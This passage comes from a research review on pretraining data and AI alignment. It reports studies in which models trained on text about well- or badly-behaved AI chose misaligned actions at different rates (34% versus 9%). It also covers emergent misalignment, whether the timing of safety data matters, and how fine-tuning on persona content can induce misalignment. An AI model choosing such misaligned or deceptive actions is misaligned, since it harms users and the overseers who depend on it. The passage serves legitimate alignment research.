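All versions then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time in the covered situations, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up better than the ordinary one, possibly because earlier exposure to bad behaviour made that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Adding good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment.

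Studies disagree on whether the new text has to come early. Tice and colleagues found that adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well after post-training as adding them throughout. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for moral dilemmas. The researchers inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of pretraining documents. After identical fine-tuning, models trained on the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest and chose fewer harmful actions in dilemmas that the training had never targeted. Models trained on the same reflections only near the end still ranked learning and creativity highest, as did models never trained on them, and chose no fewer harmful actions than those models. The advantage of starting early also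 grew with scale, from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 in one with 3 billion.

The two studies may disagree because they used different training materials. Tice and colleagues wrote thousands of documents for each situation they covered, and late training may be enough to teach such specific responses. In the study by Minder and colleagues, the model had to generalise from reflections on ordinary web pages to dilemmas about AI. The benefit shrank when the fine-tuning examples didn't express the same character, so pretraining alone did not determine the assistant's values.

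An effect of pretraining can also appear only after later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained one copy of a small Pythia model on web text and another on safety text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often, but after the same DPO, the copy trained on safety text refused more. Two models that express the same values after fine-tuning may therefore respond differently to the next stage of training.

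### Knowledge, default answers and conduct

These studies measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Bhatia, Liu and their colleagues measured default answers, the opinions a model gives when nobody tells it whose opinion to express. A base model can continue both a liberal's text and a conservative's, and fine-tuning can make either view the default without removing the model's ability to express the other. The tone of Ji's film reviews is also a default. Its rapid reversal shows that tuning had fixed it only weakly, and is little evidence about whether the model knew what a negative review was.

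Emergent misalignment and the pretraining experiments both mainly concern how models behave, but most tests of the former collect written replies rather than actions, and the latter use multiple-choice situations. A model that picks the safe option may have learned that AI systems in texts behave well, which is different from learning that people condemn deception. The model that read about badly behaved AI could have learned the same norm against deception, since the documents describe such behaviour as misaligned.

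Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that fine-tuning on human-written documents linked to misaligned characters did not reliably make models misaligned. Fine-tuning did make them misaligned when the researchers turned the same content into instructions with an assistant's responses.
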